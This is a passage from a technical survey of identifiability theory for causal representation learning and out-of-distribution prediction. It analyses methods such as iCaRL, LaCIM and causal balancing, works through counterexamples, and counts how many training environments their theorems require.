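This creates a mismatch between training and use. If a blurred photograph could show either a cow or a camel, the encoder can use the label to choose between the two shapes. A predictor trained on those shapes will look more accurate than it can be on new photographs, where the search has no label. The mismatch disappears as the noise approaches zero. Lu and colleagues expect noise to matter little when the input has many more dimensions than there are latent variables, because the input then determines z almost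 exactly.

### What the guarantee borrows

According to Proposition 1, if the graph conditions and the assumptions of Theorems 1 and 2 hold, then with infinite data iCaRL's predictor has optimal out-of-distribution generalisation, meaning the lowest possible worst-case loss over all environments. These environments include those produced by any intervention on the latent variables that creates no causal loop, leaves the mean of Y given its causes unchanged, and keeps the variance of Y given its causes within a finite range.

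The optimality result comes from Arjovsky's 2021 thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*. According to Lu and colleagues, Theorem A.1 of the thesis shows that an optimal predictor uses only the direct causes of Y, is the same in every environment, and can be learned from a single environment's data if the causes can take all their possible values there. The exponential-family prior meets this condition because its density is positive everywhere.

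iCaRL adds a way to obtain the direct causes from raw inputs. The proof of Proposition 1 assumes that phase two finds them. If phase two selects the wrong variables, the theorem from the thesis does not apply to the resulting predictor.

### Where the pairwise rule fails

Conditioning on a common effect makes its causes dependent, but so does conditioning on anything further downstream. Suppose an animal's breed A and diet B determine its build C, and only the build determines the label Y:

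A → C ← B, C → Y

This graph meets all four conditions. A and B are independent but become dependent given Y, so the rule classifies both as direct causes, although neither is.

The table gives the correlations within one environment for this graph and three others. Each variable is the sum of its parents and a Gaussian noise term with variance 1, except B in the last graph, which is 0.5A plus enough noise to give B a variance of 1.

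| Graph | Pair | Correlation | Correlation given Y | Rule accepts the pair? | Direct causes in the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → Y ← B | A, B | 0 | −0.50 | Yes | A and B |
| A → C ← B, C → Y | A, B | 0 | −0.33 | Yes | None |
| A → C ← B, C → Y | A, C | 0.58 | 0.33 | No | C |
| A → Y → D ← B | B, D | 0.50 | 0.71 | Yes | None |
| A → Y ← B, A → B | A, B | 0.50 | −0.14 | No | A and B |

In the breed-and-diet graph, the rule also discards C, the only direct cause. This does not depend on the numbers chosen. If we measure dependence by mutual information I, then

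I(A; C | Y) = I(A; C) − I(A; Y)

because A affects Y only through C. The dependence between A and C therefore always falls when Y is given, and the same holds for B and C.

If the rule had only added A and B to C, prediction would not suffer in the limit of infinite data, because Y is independent of A and B given C and the best predictor would ignore them. But a predictor that uses A and B without C has a mean squared error of 2, compared with 1 for a predictor that uses C. It also relies on how A and B affect C, which may change. In an environment where breed and diet affect build in the opposite direction, so that C = −A − B plus noise, the error of the predictor that uses A and B rises to 10, while the error of the one that uses C stays at 1.

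The graph A → Y → D ← B is more worrying because it makes the rule select a spurious feature. Let Y be the animal, D the brightness of the background, and B the time of day, which varies between environments. Brightness depends on both the animal and the time of day. Once the animal is known, the time of day explains more of the remaining variation in brightness, so B and D become more dependent. The rule selects B and D and rejects the true cause, A.

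In training, the resulting predictor has a lower error than A alone (0.67 against 1). If the variance of the noise in D then rises from 1 to 100, the predictor's error rises to about 45. iCaRL can therefore produce the kind of predictor it was designed to avoid, even if phase one recovers every latent variable perfectly.

The last row of the table shows the opposite error. When two causes of Y are already dependent, conditioning on Y can weaken their dependence, and the rule then misses both.

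The appendices of the 2021 version do not discuss these graphs. In principle, the single-cause algorithm would do better on the second and third graphs, since it could identify C as the cause in one and D as an effect in the other. But iCaRL runs that algorithm only when no pair passes, and in both graphs a pair does. Proposition 1 therefore requires either a more careful search for causes or stronger conditions on the graph.

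### LaCIM: letting the target separate causes from context

The latent causal invariant model, or LaCIM, of Sun and colleagues needs no pairwise tests. It divides the latent variables into causes s and context v from the start. Both produce the input, but only the causes produce the target:

x = f_x(s, v) + noise

y = f_y(s) + noise

A hidden confounder c affects both s and v, which makes them dependent. In Sun and colleagues' example, someone photographs dogs mostly on grass on sunny mornings and cats mostly in snow on winter evenings, so c is the time and weather. The environment can change how often each value of c occurs and how c affects s and v, but it cannot change f_x or f_y.

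The main theorem assumes that c takes R distinct values. Given c and the environment, the latent variables are independent and follow exponential-family distributions. Since nobody observes c, their distribution within one environment is a mixture of R factorised distributions. The theorem also requires:

- noise whose characteristic function is non-zero almost everywhere
- twice-differentiable, linearly independent statistics that together cover some open region
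- one-to-one functions f_x and f_y, with continuous first and second derivatives for f_x
- sufficiently varied environments

The last requirement is that the m environments mix the R confounder values in sufficiently different proportions, which requires m ≥ R, and that the natural parameters vary enough across environments and confounder values. For q_s causes with k_s statistics each and q_v context variables with k_v each, the second condition requires mR ≥ max(k_s·q_s, k_v·q_v) + 1.

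Under these conditions, any model with a perfect fit recovers the statistics of the causes and those of the context, each up to reordering and a shift, without mixing the two groups. It also recovers the distribution of y given s.

Causes can be separated from context because x and y share the causes s but not the context v. Without noise, the target would be f_y(s). A second model that fits the data must produce the same noise-free target from its own causes s̃, so f̃_y(s̃) = f_y(s). Since f̃_y is one-to-one, s̃ is a function of s alone and does not mix in context variables such as pasture.

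This relies heavily on f_y being one-to-one. If f_y is continuous, the causes cannot have more dimensions than the target, so a target that is a single number can have only one cause. The one-to-one assumption excludes even Y = A + B + N, because A = 1 and B = 2 give the same noise-free target as A = 2 and B = 1.

A second theorem covers categorical targets and more general latent distributions, but it shows only that an identifiable model can approximate the true data distribution arbitrarily well in every training environment. This does not guarantee that the model's latent variables are close to the true ones.

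LaCIM also excludes effects of Y. Sun and colleagues consider cases where the input and the target arise together, such as when a clinician records a patient's disease status during an ultrasound scan. Lu and colleagues object that some latent variables may be effects of the target, as X₂ is in the three-line example. Sun and colleagues later published LaCIM under the title *Recovering Latent Causal Factor for Generalization to Distributional Shifts*.

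### What a single domain can identify

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2020) use almost the same graph in *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, but claim to need only one training environment, which they call a domain. In their causal semantic generative model, "semantic" variables s cause the label and "variation" variables v do not.

They justify the graph by imagining interventions as a photographer takes a picture and labels it. Distracting the photographer may change the label but not the picture, so the label does not cause the picture. Breaking a camera sensor changes the picture but not the label, so the picture does not cause the label. Changing the object's shape changes both. The variables s and v may be correlated, as desks are with workspaces and beds with bedrooms, and only this correlation may change between domains.

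The model assumes additive noise, a one-to-one mixing function f(s, v) with bounded derivatives, and a one-to-one function g(s) that gives the mean of y or, if y is categorical, its class probabilities. It does not require exponential families or an auxiliary variable. The identification theorem also requires the log-density of the latent variables and its first two derivatives to be bounded. The noise in x must either become vanishingly small or meet iVAE's condition on the noise's characteristic function.

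If the learned model then matches the true joint distribution of x and y, the learned s contains the same information as the true s and nothing from v, which means the causes are block identifiable. The learned v may still contain information about s, and the theorem does not separate the individual causes.

As in LaCIM, the label separates s from v. A noise-free photograph determines s and v, and the average label for that photograph is g(s). Any two models that fit the data must give the same average, so their semantic variables must be functions of each other. This rules out the 45-degree blends of shape and pasture, because the label would depend on both blends and the model lets it depend only on s.

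The bounded log-density condition rules out a perfect correlation. If every desk stood in a workspace and every bed in a bedroom, no one could tell whether the label referred to the furniture or the room. Taken literally, the condition also excludes Gaussian latent variables, whose log-density falls without limit.

Requiring g to be one-to-one is also restrictive. With two classes, g(s) is determined by a single probability, so a continuous g allows only one semantic variable. This matters little for prediction, because if the label depends on A + B, we can take the sum as s and put the remaining information about A and B into v.

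Liu and colleagues' graph removes much of the difficulty, which makes the single-domain result less surprising. In the three-line example, X₂ improves the prediction of Y even when X₁ is known exactly, whereas in this graph the context adds no information about the label once s is known. With unlimited data, an ordinary classifier would therefore also learn g(s) from noise-free photographs, at least for the combinations of s and v that occur in training.

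Context becomes useful when the input leaves s uncertain. Liu and colleagues give the example of a handwritten digit that could be a 3 or a 5. The best guess then depends on which digits, and which accompanying features, are common in the domain. They bound the resulting error in a test domain, up to higher-order terms in the noise, by

σ⁴ · B_f⁴ · B_g² · E‖∇ log[p_test(s, v)/p_train(s, v)]‖²

Here σ² is the total variance of the noise in x, while B_f and B_g limit how quickly f⁻¹ and g change. The left-hand side of the inequality is the mean squared difference between the learned prediction and the best possible one in the test domain. Halving σ divides the bound by 16. The last factor measures how much the latent distribution has shifted, and it can become infinite if the test domain contains combinations of latent values that never occur in training.

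To reduce this last factor, Liu and colleagues propose predicting with the independent prior p(s)p(v), under which a desk is as likely in a bedroom as in any other room. If unlabelled inputs from the test domain are available, the model can instead learn that domain's prior from them. They also prove that the model's predictions are then optimal in that domain if it has identified s and fits the distribution of the new inputs perfectly.

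### Causal balancing: recovering the spurious variable

Wang, Saxon and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization*, reverse the strategy. They recover the spurious variables and then resample the training data so that these no longer predict the label. Their graph is

Y → x ← z

The label Y is now a direct cause of the input x, and z contains the other features, such as colour or background. The model is x = f_Y(z) + noise, with a separate mixing function f_Y for each label. How x depends on Y and z stays fixed across environments, but the correlation between Y and z changes.

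In a balanced distribution, all labels are equally common and Y is independent of z. Wang and colleagues prove that the best classifier for such a distribution has the lowest worst-case loss among the classifiers that are optimal for some environment in their family. The proof assumes that the noise-free parts of x that reveal Y and z can be separated, with independent noise in each. It also assumes that the environments are so diverse that, whenever Y and z are dependent in one environment, the best classifier for that environment does worse than random guessing in another. For example, a classifier that relies on pasture would do worse than random guessing in a country where most camels stand on grass and most cows on sand.

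To balance real data, the method first fits a variational autoencoder with a factorised exponential-family prior p(z|y, e). It then computes the probability of each label given z. This is a propensity score, which statisticians use to compare treated and untreated patients with similar characteristics; here, the label takes the place of the treatment. For each training example, the method adds a number *a* of examples that have different labels but the most similar scores. If 90 per cent of the animals on green pasture are cows, pairing each animal there with one of the other species makes the two species equally common there.

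With m classes and perfect matches, the probability of a label given z in the resampled data is

[1/(a + 1)] · [a/(m − 1) + (m − a − 1)/(m − 1) · p(y|z, e)]

Setting a = m − 1 gives each label a probability of 1/m, which is complete balance. With ten classes and a = 4, a label's probability falls from 0.9 to about 0.19. In practice, matches are only approximate, and a larger a forces the method to accept worse ones, so choosing a means trading match quality against balance.

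The identifiability theorem in Wang and colleagues requires nk + 1 label–environment pairs with an invertible matrix of parameter differences. It guarantees recovery of the statistics of z only up to a single invertible linear map, so the recovered variables could be mixtures of colour and background. This would suffice for balancing, because the propensity score depends on z only through its statistics, and an invertible map that is the same for all labels leaves the score unchanged.

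However, the theorem does not hold as stated, because its assumptions allow z to mean different things for different labels. Suppose the greenness of the pasture has mean zero, with variance 1 for cows and 4 for camels. A second model can halve the greenness variable for camels only and undo the halving in the camels' mixing function. It produces the same photographs and satisfies all the assumptions, but the two models' statistics are equal for cows and differ by a factor of four for camels, so no single linear map relates them.

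In the second model, greenness has variance 1 for both animals and is independent of the label. The propensity score is then the same for every photograph, so matching on it doesn't remove the correlation. Adding environments doesn't solve this, because the same rescaling works in all of them. In practice, models usually use one decoder network for all the labels, which may lead it to represent greenness the same way for cows and camels, but the theorem doesn't assume this.

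## How many environments the theorems need, and how different they must be

iVAE and its successors all assume sufficient variability. A new condition often means data from another country, hospital or laboratory, so the number of conditions largely decides whether anyone can rely on these theorems.

### The counts for ten latent variables

In the earlier example of ten Gaussian latent variables with changing means and variances (n = 10, k = 2), iVAE requires 21 conditions. If the environment is the only auxiliary variable, that means 21 environments.

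Causal balancing uses the same formula but counts label–environment pairs. With m labels and E environments, Wang and colleagues require mE to exceed nk. Two labels and 11 environments would be enough, as would ten labels and three environments. Wang and colleagues also say the columns of L must be orthogonal, but linear independence is enough to make L invertible. iCaRL also counts pairs. Its statistics include the outputs of the network that represents dependence, so ten latent variables require 21 pairs plus one for each output.

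LaCIM requires the number of environments multiplied by the number of confounder values to reach a minimum. The larger of the two groups, causes or context, sets that minimum, because the target already separates the groups and the variation only has to separate the variables within each. With five causes and five context variables, the product must be at least 11. But LaCIM's causes cannot have more dimensions than its target, so a target that is a single number allows only one cause. The other nine variables must then be context, which raises the minimum to 19. Five environments and four confounder values would be enough. However, researchers do not observe the confounder, so they cannot easily tell whether their data meet this condition.

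| Method | What it counts | Minimum | Ten latent variables, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iVAE | conditions | nk + 1 | 21 |
| iCaRL | label–environment pairs | K + 1 | 21, plus one per network output |
| Causal balancing | label–environment pairs | nk + 1 | 21 |
| LaCIM | environments × confounder values | max(k_s·q_s, k_v·q_v) + 1 | 11 with five causes, 19 with one |

### How much labels can contribute

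Counting pairs makes the requirement look easy to meet, because m labels and E environments give mE − 1 differences from a reference pair. These differences may not be independent, however. Suppose the label and the environment make separate contributions to the natural parameters:

λ(y, e) = a(y) + b(e)

Every column of L is then a sum of a label difference a(y) − a(y₀) and an environment difference b(e) − b(e₀). There are m − 1 label differences and E − 1 environment differences, so L has at most (m − 1) + (E − 1) independent columns. Ten labels and three environments give 29 columns, but at most 11 are independent, and the example requires 20. With ten labels, we would therefore need 12 environments instead of three. With two labels, we would need 20 environments instead of 11, so a binary label reduces the number of environments needed by only one.

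Invariance itself can force the parameters into this form. If none of the latent variables is an effect of Y, then Y depends on them in the same way in every environment, and Bayes' rule gives

log p(z|y, e) = log p(z|e) + log p(y|z) − log p(y|e)

The first term depends on the environment but not the label, the second depends on the label but not the environment, and the third does not involve z. As long as no weighted combination of the statistics is constant, each natural parameter must therefore be the sum of a function of the environment and a function of the label. The invariance that makes these causes useful for prediction thus also limits how much the labels can help us find them.

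For effects of Y, unlike its causes, the label and the environment can multiply in the natural parameters, so new pairs of label and environment can add new directions. In the three-line example, let the noise on Y have variance 1 in every environment. Given Y = y, the cause X₁ is Gaussian with natural parameters y and −(τ₁ + 1)/2, where τ₁ is its precision before conditioning on Y. The label changes only the first parameter and the environment only the second. The effect X₂ has parameters yτ₃ and −τ₃/2, where τ₃ is the precision of its own noise, so the label and the environment multiply in the first parameter.

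iCaRL's theorem allows a single environment if Y takes enough suitable values. In this example, no set of values is suitable. The second parameter of X₁ stays the same throughout one environment, which gives L a row of zeros however many values Y takes.

### Why invariant causes must shift too

L has an inverse only if the distribution of every latent variable, including the invariant causes, changes across environments. Only the way Y depends on the invariant causes must stay the same. For example, two countries can have different mixes of animal shapes, as long as an animal of a given shape is equally likely to be a cow in both. Zheng and Zhang (2023), in *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity*, point out that most earlier results with auxiliary variables need every latent variable to shift in this way and guarantee nothing if even one does not.

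Adding the label to the auxiliary variable helps, because cows and camels have different shapes even if both countries have the same mix of animals, but it may not be enough. Suppose shape is the only cause of the label and has the same distribution everywhere. Then its distribution given the label is also the same everywhere, so only the m − 1 differences between labels can contribute to its rows of L. With two labels there is one such difference, but a Gaussian whose mean and variance both change needs two. L therefore has no inverse, no matter how many countries we add.

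### Recovering only the variables that change

In *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2022) allow some latent variables to keep the same distribution in every environment, while the distributions of the other n_s variables change. They call the first group invariant, but "stable" avoids confusion with invariant causes, because stable variables need not cause Y, and the distribution of an invariant cause can change between environments.

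Kong and colleagues' first theorem recovers each changing variable separately from 2n_s + 1 environments, where n_s is the number of changing variables. It assumes that all latent variables are independent within each environment and have smooth, positive densities, but it does not require an exponential family. Its condition on the environments concerns the slope and curvature of each changing variable's log-density. These are two quantities per variable, so the condition uses 2n_s environments, each compared with one reference environment. If four of the ten variables change, nine environments are enough. Kong and colleagues set n_s to 4 on benchmarks with only four environments, five fewer than the theorem assumes.

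Recovering the changing variables as a block takes only n_s + 1 environments, or five in this example. Li, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Identification for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, and Sun, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Learning of Nonlinear Independent Representations*, both prove this. The proof starts with the subtraction step from iVAE. The stable variables have the same density in every environment, so they cancel, leaving only the changing variables of each model. Now differentiate with respect to one of the second model's stable variables, z̃_c. The second model's side vanishes, and the true model's side becomes

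Σᵢ dᵢ(u) · ∂zᵢ/∂z̃_c = 0

The sum runs over the true changing variables, and dᵢ(u) is the difference in the slope of variable i's log-density between environment u and the reference. With n_s linearly independent equations, every derivative ∂zᵢ/∂z̃_c must be zero, so the true changing variables depend only on the second model's changing variables. Zheng and Zhang obtain the same count even when the changing variables depend on one another, because the argument works without factoring their joint density.

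This result does not guarantee that the recovered stable variables are free of the changing ones. Suppose two stable variables, which are independent standard Gaussians, describe the animal's shape, and the distribution of pasture changes between environments. A second model can rotate the two shape variables by an angle that depends on pasture. For any given pasture, the rotated variables are still independent standard Gaussians, so they are statistically independent of pasture in every environment. The second model therefore fits the data perfectly however many environments there are, even though its supposedly stable variables are functions of both shape and pasture. A method that discards the changing variables would not remove the spurious feature.

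Kong and colleagues' second theorem claims block identifiability of the stable variables, but it relies on an assumption that cannot hold when a stable variable is continuous. The assumption is that any set of latent values with positive probability differs in probability between at least two environments, unless the set restricts only the stable variables. Consider all the points where the stable variable is above its median and a changing variable is positive, or where neither is true. This set has a probability of exactly one half in every environment, so it violates the assumption. Kong and colleagues consider violations very unlikely when there are many sufficiently different environments, but this one occurs however many there are and however much they differ. Li and colleagues also use a version of the assumption, as do Zheng and Zhang.

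Kong and colleagues keep the changing variables. They assume that each one is an increasing function of an underlying variable with a fixed distribution, and that only the function changes between environments. They predict Y partly from these underlying variables. In effect, the classifier uses how green a pasture is compared with others in the same country. This requires unlabelled photographs from the test country, which then also counts as one of the environments.

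Li and colleagues combine partial recovery with labels. They divide the latent variables into those that depend on the environment only, the label only, both or neither, and they require one more label–environment pair than there are variables in the first three groups. Here too, more labels do not help recover style variables in an image that depend only on the environment, so three environments allow at most two such variables, even with a hundred labels.

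Adding an environment can also weaken the guarantee. Sun, Ng and colleagues describe a case where only z₁ changes between the first two environments, while a third changes z₂ as well. The first two environments are enough to recover z₁ by itself, because it is the only variable in the changing block. With all three, the theorem guarantees recovery of z₁ and z₂ only as a block. In their simulation, training on the environments in sequence gave z₁ a mean correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.785, against 0.68 for joint training. The information is still in the data, but joint training does not use the fact that z₂ was stable across the first two environments.

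### Finding a causal graph with two auxiliary environments

Two recent results need only a base environment and two auxiliary ones, regardless of the number of variables. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (Montagna, 2025) assumes Gaussian noise, while *Causal learning with the invariance principle* (Montagna and Locatello, 2026) allows arbitrary noise distributions. In both, the researcher observes the causal variables X directly, and only their noise terms S are hidden. Since X = f(S) for an invertible f, the model has the same form as nonlinear independent component analysis, but the main goal is to recover the causal graph.

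Recovering the graph is easier than recovering the latent variables. Montagna explains that recovering the latent variables requires knowing the Jacobian of f⁻¹ at every point, up to harmless changes. The graph depends only on which entries of the Jacobian are zero, which can be determined from a single point unless an entry that is nonzero elsewhere happens to be zero there.

Montagna uses the point where every noise term equals its mean, because the slopes of the Gaussian log-densities are zero there. Comparing the second derivatives of log p(x) at this point between the base and each auxiliary environment gives two matrices, JᵀΩ₁J and JᵀΩ₂J. Here J is the Jacobian of f⁻¹, and the diagonal matrices Ω₁ and Ω₂ contain the changes in each noise term's precision. The two matrices determine the rows of J up to order and scale if the ratio of the two changes differs for every noise term. For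 example, precisions of (1, 1, 1) in the base environment and (2, 3, 4) and (4, 3, 2) in the auxiliary ones give changes of (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1), with ratios of 3, 1 and 1/3. The order can then be resolved because the graph has no loops. Changes in the means don't help, because they move a Gaussian density without changing the curvature of its logarithm.

To handle other noise distributions, Montagna and Locatello compare gradients. Suppose X₁ causes X₂. For each auxiliary environment, they take the gradient of log p⁰(x) − log pᵉ(x), where p⁰ is the base density. Its second component is ∂s₂/∂x₂ multiplied by the change in the slope of the log-density of S₂. Dividing this component for the first auxiliary environment by the same component for the second cancels ∂s₂/∂x₂. The ratio then depends only on S₂, so it is independent of X₁. The corresponding ratio for the first component generally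 involves both noise terms and so depends on X₂, and this asymmetry identifies which variable is the effect.

Montagna and Locatello also show that, if the graph has no loops, the same three environments identify f itself up to trivial changes. Without loops, the Jacobian is triangular once the variables are in causal order. This restriction on f replaces the additional environments that nonlinear independent component analysis normally needs.

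Neither result applies directly to photographs, because pixels are not the causal variables and there is no reason to expect the function from latent variables to pixels to be triangular. One could first recover the latent variables with another method and then look for their graph, but that would again require the larger number of environments. Both papers also need the distribution of every noise term to change across environments, including the noise on Y if Y is part of the graph. This conflicts with the definition of an invariant cause, which requires the distribution of Y given its causes to stay the same.

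### Are the counts necessary?

A proof may require more environments than are needed to recover the latent variables. Suppose shape (z₁) and pasture (z₂) are zero-mean Gaussian variables with precisions (1, 1) in one environment and (2, 1) in another. iVAE requires three environments here and needs both variables to shift, yet these two environments are enough if the mixing is smooth. Comparing them reveals z₁², so one of the second model's variables must equal shape up to scale and sign. The other must have the same distribution for every value of shape. At each value of shape, this other variable is a smooth, one-to-one function of pasture, and its distribution stays the same only if that function does not vary with shape. The second model therefore recovers pasture too.

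This works for one stable variable but not for two, because we could rotate the two by an angle that depends on the other variables. Requiring every variable to shift is therefore slightly too strong, but at most one can stay the same if we want to recover each variable separately under an unrestricted mixing function.

Recovering each variable also requires a minimum number of conditions. With C conditions, the data determine the density in one condition and its C − 1 comparisons with the others. Latent values that give the same results in all these comparisons form surfaces of at least n − C + 1 dimensions. If a surface has two or more dimensions, a second model can move latent values around within it, as stirring moves a liquid without compressing it, and leave every density unchanged. So fewer than n conditions are not enough to recover each variable unless f is restricted. For the ten-variable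 example, at least 10 conditions are necessary and 21 are sufficient. Montagna and Locatello also describe growth in the number of conditions in proportion to the number of variables as unavoidable for independent component analysis.

Simulations do not show a consistent threshold for the number of environments. Kong and colleagues tested two changing and two stable variables, for which their first theorem requires five environments. The MCC of the changing variables was 0.67 with three environments, 0.80 with five, 0.90 with seven and 0.91 with nine. Sun, Ng and colleagues used four changing variables and found that the MCC stopped improving at nine environments, which equals 2n_s + 1. In LaCIM's simulation, Sun and colleagues kept the total number of samples fixed. Going from three environments to five raised the MCC of the context from 0.63 to 0.71, but the MCC of the causes stayed at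 0.84.

Kong and colleagues' formula for their simulated data gives both changing variables the same variance within each environment. If their code does the same, the theorem's condition fails and a rotated solution fits the data equally well. The theorem then could not explain the high scores, which would have to come from something else, such as the network's tendency to learn simple functions.

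The gap between theory and simulation is much larger in *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures*, by Xu, Parkkonen and colleagues (2026). They study linear mixtures of latent variables that may depend on one another, where each environment rescales the variables. Their theorem assumes one environment for every product of four scaling factors, which means 70 environments for five variables and 715 for ten. In simulations with ten variables, ten environments gave an average correlation of 0.998 between true and recovered variables. Xu and colleagues say the number in their theorem is sufficient but not necessary. The simulations don't show that nonlinear methods can work with so few environments, because linearity is a strong restriction on f.

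### Environments that barely differ

Researchers often defend the assumption of sufficient variability by arguing that it fails only by coincidence. Sun and colleagues argue that the parameters that violate LaCIM's diversity condition form a set of measure zero, and Montagna and Locatello prove a similar result for a broad class of their models. For iVAE, the determinant of L is a polynomial in the natural parameters, so it is almost surely nonzero if we draw those parameters at random from a continuous distribution.

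However, real parameters need not behave like random draws. Additive parameters and stable variables also form sets of measure zero, but both can follow from the causal structure. The invariance of Y given its causes is enough to produce additive parameters.

A determinant can also be so close to zero that the guarantee has little practical value. Suppose the precisions of shape and pasture are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3.01) in three environments. The theorem holds, because

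det L = (−1/2)(−1.005) − (−1)(−1/2) = 0.0025

But the 45-degree blends of shape and pasture are almost as good a solution. They are uncorrelated in the first two environments and have a correlation of only 0.0017 in the third. Detecting a correlation that small at two standard errors would take about 1.4 million photographs, even if we could observe the blends directly. If the precisions are instead (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 3), the correlation in the second environment is −0.33, and 36 photographs are enough to detect it.

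The proof recovers the statistics by multiplying the log-density comparisons by the inverse of Lᵀ, which also magnifies any errors in the comparisons. In the nearly singular case, an error of 0.01 in the comparisons can grow to about 6 in the recovered z₁² and z₂², which average 1 in the first environment. With the more varied precisions, the same error grows to at most 0.02. These figures are more informative than the determinant, which depends on the units of the latent variables.

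Simulations tend to avoid this problem. Kong and colleagues, for example, drew means between −4 and 4 and variances between 0.01 and 1, so their environments usually differed a great deal. The results are therefore weak evidence of what would happen with photographs from two similar countries.

### Checking variability from data

Xu and colleagues suggest two informal checks. The first is to compute the covariance matrix of the observations in each environment. If these matrices are nearly identical or linearly dependent, the environments probably don't vary enough. This check makes sense for linear mixtures, where changing the latent variables' scales has a simple effect on the covariances. With a nonlinear mixing function, pixel covariances can differ in complicated ways even when the latent variables all change in the same proportion.

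The subtraction step in iVAE's proof suggests a way to check the rank of L in the nonlinear case. A classifier trained to distinguish environments can estimate the differences log p(x|u) − log p(x|u₀) even when f is unknown. If x is noise-free, the number of linearly independent differences, ignoring added constants, equals the rank of L. In the earlier example with precisions of (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), the rank is 1, but the theorem requires 2.

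However, a researcher must know nk to interpret the rank, and can't just add environments until the rank stops rising. In the example, adding an environment with precisions (4, 4) leaves the rank at 1, which could mean either that there is only one statistic to recover or that the new environment repeats the same kind of change. Estimation errors also make it hard to distinguish a very small difference from none.

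The second check is to train the model several times from different random starting points and compare the recovered variables. Xu and colleagues interpret low agreement as a sign of insufficient variability. They ran a related test on brain scans from 565 people, treating each person as an environment, and found an average correlation of 0.88 between the components from 20 resampled datasets and those from the full data. But disagreement can also result from poor optimisation or too little data, and agreement does not prove that the solution is correct, because networks with the same architecture may all converge to the same wrong answer.

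Montagna and Locatello report that, in their setting, the observed variables can show whether some noise terms have not shifted. In the simplest case, if the noise of the last variable in the causal order has the same distribution in two environments, the difference between the two environments' log-densities does not depend on that variable. Testing for this requires measurements of the causal variables themselves, which someone who starts from photographs does not have.

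## When hidden variables depend on one another

Sufficient variability concerns how much the latent distributions change between conditions. iVAE's factorised prior also requires the latent variables to be mutually independent within each condition, but many real variables are not. Zheng and Zhang give the example of smoking frequency, smoking duration and type of tobacco product, which are related to one another and all contribute to lung cancer. Even initially independent causes can become dependent once the auxiliary variable includes the label.

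### Two causes of one label

Take the earlier example of two independent causes, Y = X₁ + X₂ + N, where X₁, X₂ and N are Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1. Each cause has a covariance of 1 with Y, and Y has a variance of 3. Conditioning on Y therefore subtracts 1/3 from every entry of the causes' covariance matrix:

Var(X₁ | Y) = Var(X₂ | Y) = 1 − 1/3 = 2/3

Cov(X₁, X₂ | Y) = 0 − 1/3 = −1/3

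This gives the correlation of −1/2 that iCaRL uses to search for causes. A prior p(z|y, e) that treats the two causes as independent is therefore wrong, simply because both cause Y.

A factorised model can still fit the data perfectly. Replace the causes with their scaled sum and difference:

S = (X₁ + X₂)/√2

D = (X₁ − X₂)/√2

Given Y, S has variance 1/3, D has variance 1, and their covariance is (2/3 − 2/3)/2 = 0. A model with S and D as its latent variables satisfies the factorised prior, and its mixing function can convert them back into X₁ and X₂ before applying f. Adding environments will not reveal the error if the two causes have equal variances within each environment, even if their means and the noise on Y change.

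iVAE's theorem offers no protection, because it assumes that the true latent variables are independent in each condition. Here S and D are independent and the causes are not. If the causes' means, their shared variance and the noise on Y all vary enough, S and D meet every assumption of the theorem, which then guarantees that the learner recovers S and D instead of the causes.

If the causes' variances differ, then for any two environments the causes can be linearly combined into variables that are independent given Y in both. This is generally impossible with three environments whose variances change in different proportions. The theorem assumes a perfect fit, so it doesn't guarantee what a factorised model would learn in that case.

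Replacing the causes with S and D does not harm prediction. Y equals √2·S + N, so a predictor can use S alone, and neither variable contains a spurious feature. But the replacement would make iCaRL's search for causes fail, because S and D are independent before and after conditioning on Y.

### Blends that include a spurious feature

The damage is greater when a cause and a spurious feature depend on each other. Suppose the auxiliary variable is the country, which takes three values. In each country, shape z₁ and pasture z₂ are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and only their correlation differs between countries.

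| Country | Correlation of shape and pasture | Variance of (z₁ + z₂)/√2 | Variance of (z₁ − z₂)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| u₁ | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| u₂ | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The two blends have a covariance of (1 − 1)/2 = 0 in every country. Their natural parameters are −1/2 times their precisions, which gives L a determinant of −2/9, so sufficient variability also holds. iVAE's theorem for k = 1 therefore applies to the blends and not to shape and pasture. With unlimited data and perfect training, a learner would recover the blends, each an equal mixture of shape and pasture. A predictor that keeps only one blend still relies partly on pasture, and keeping both removes no information.

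This example is realistic. Invariant prediction was designed to solve this problem, in which the correlation between animal and background changes from country to country.

### Dependence that stays fixed

Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020), in *ICE-BeeM*, allow some dependence without requiring any more conditions. Their prior is

p(z|u) = [μ(z)/Z(u)] · exp(T₁(z₁)·λ₁(u) + … + Tₙ(zₙ)·λₙ(u))

The baseline μ(z) can be any function of all the latent variables together, so it can make them dependent. But the condition u acts on each variable separately, which is why the framework is called independently modulated component analysis.

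The subtraction step in iVAE's proof cancels the baseline whether or not the baseline factorises. The step that reduces the linear map to a reordering requires only that each statistic depend on a single latent variable. Khemakhem and colleagues therefore need nk + 1 conditions, as iVAE does, but their theorem assumes noise-free inputs. The joint baseline makes Z(u) hard to compute, so they train an energy-based model, which learns a density without normalising it.

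For Gaussian variables, fixed dependence requires the off-diagonal entry of the inverse covariance matrix to stay the same, but the correlation can change. In the two-cause example, this entry is 1 whatever the variances of the causes. The correlation given Y is −0.50 if both causes have a precision of 1, but −0.35 if one precision rises to 3.

The reason is visible in the log-density of Y given its causes:

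log p(y|x₁, x₂) = y·x₁ + y·x₂ − (x₁ + x₂)²/2 − y²/2 + constant

The label multiplies each cause separately. The only term that combines the causes, −x₁x₂, involves neither the label nor the environment, so it belongs in the baseline. ICE-BeeM's prior therefore covers the example that iVAE's prior gets wrong. It also covers a yes-or-no label whose log-odds are a sum of separate terms, one for each cause.

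Other labels fall outside it, such as one that counts an animal as a cow only when it has both horns and hooves. The log-odds then contain an interaction between the two, and the label changes the strength of that interaction. A change in the noise on Y similarly changes the coefficient of x₁x₂. The three countries in the table also fall outside it, because the off-diagonal entry is 0 in the first, −2/3 in the second and 2/3 in the third.

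### Dependence that changes

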